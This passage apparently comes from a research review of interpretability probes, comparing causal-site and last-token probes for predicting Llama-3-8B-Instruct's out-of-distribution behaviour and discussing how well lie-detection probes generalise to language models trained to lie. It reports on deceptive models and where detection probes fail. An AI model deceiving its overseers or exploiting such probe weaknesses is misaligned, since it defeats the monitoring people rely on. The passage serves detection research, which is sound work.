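In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks after a change such as a new currency, another language or added typos. Their best method copies the causal variable's state from the new prompt into prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and checks whether the outputs change accordingly. It gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 changed settings. On the price task, its ranking score fell from 0.91 to 0.86 when the currency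 changed, while the score of an ordinary probe at the last token fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

That comparison changes both the site and the method. A fairer one uses the same kind of probe at the causal site and at the last token. The causal site did better in six of the ten settings, by 0.02 to 0.22, and the other four were practically ties. This supports the argument, but the advantage is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Some sites in early layers also passed the swap test with a high IIA but still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes the variables at those sites whether or not its final answer is right.

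The evidence is less direct for deception. When Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted lies to their trained liars, the balanced accuracy of the probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill's fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. Identifying a causal variable should prevent this kind of failure. But part of the drop came from the threshold, since the ranking score fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better without identifying any causal variable. On seven of these liars, their probes had ranking scores above 0.90 for four, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. More varied training data and larger probes may therefore provide some of the robustness that people hope to get from causal variables.

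There may also be no single deception variable to find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the best universal probe improved the ranking score by only 0.032 over a baseline, compared with 0.108 when each type of deception had its own best probe. The 0.108 is an upper bound because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. A direct test would train the same kind of probe at two sites, one that had passed swap tests for deception and one that had failed them, and then compare the probes on a type of lie that was not in their training data.
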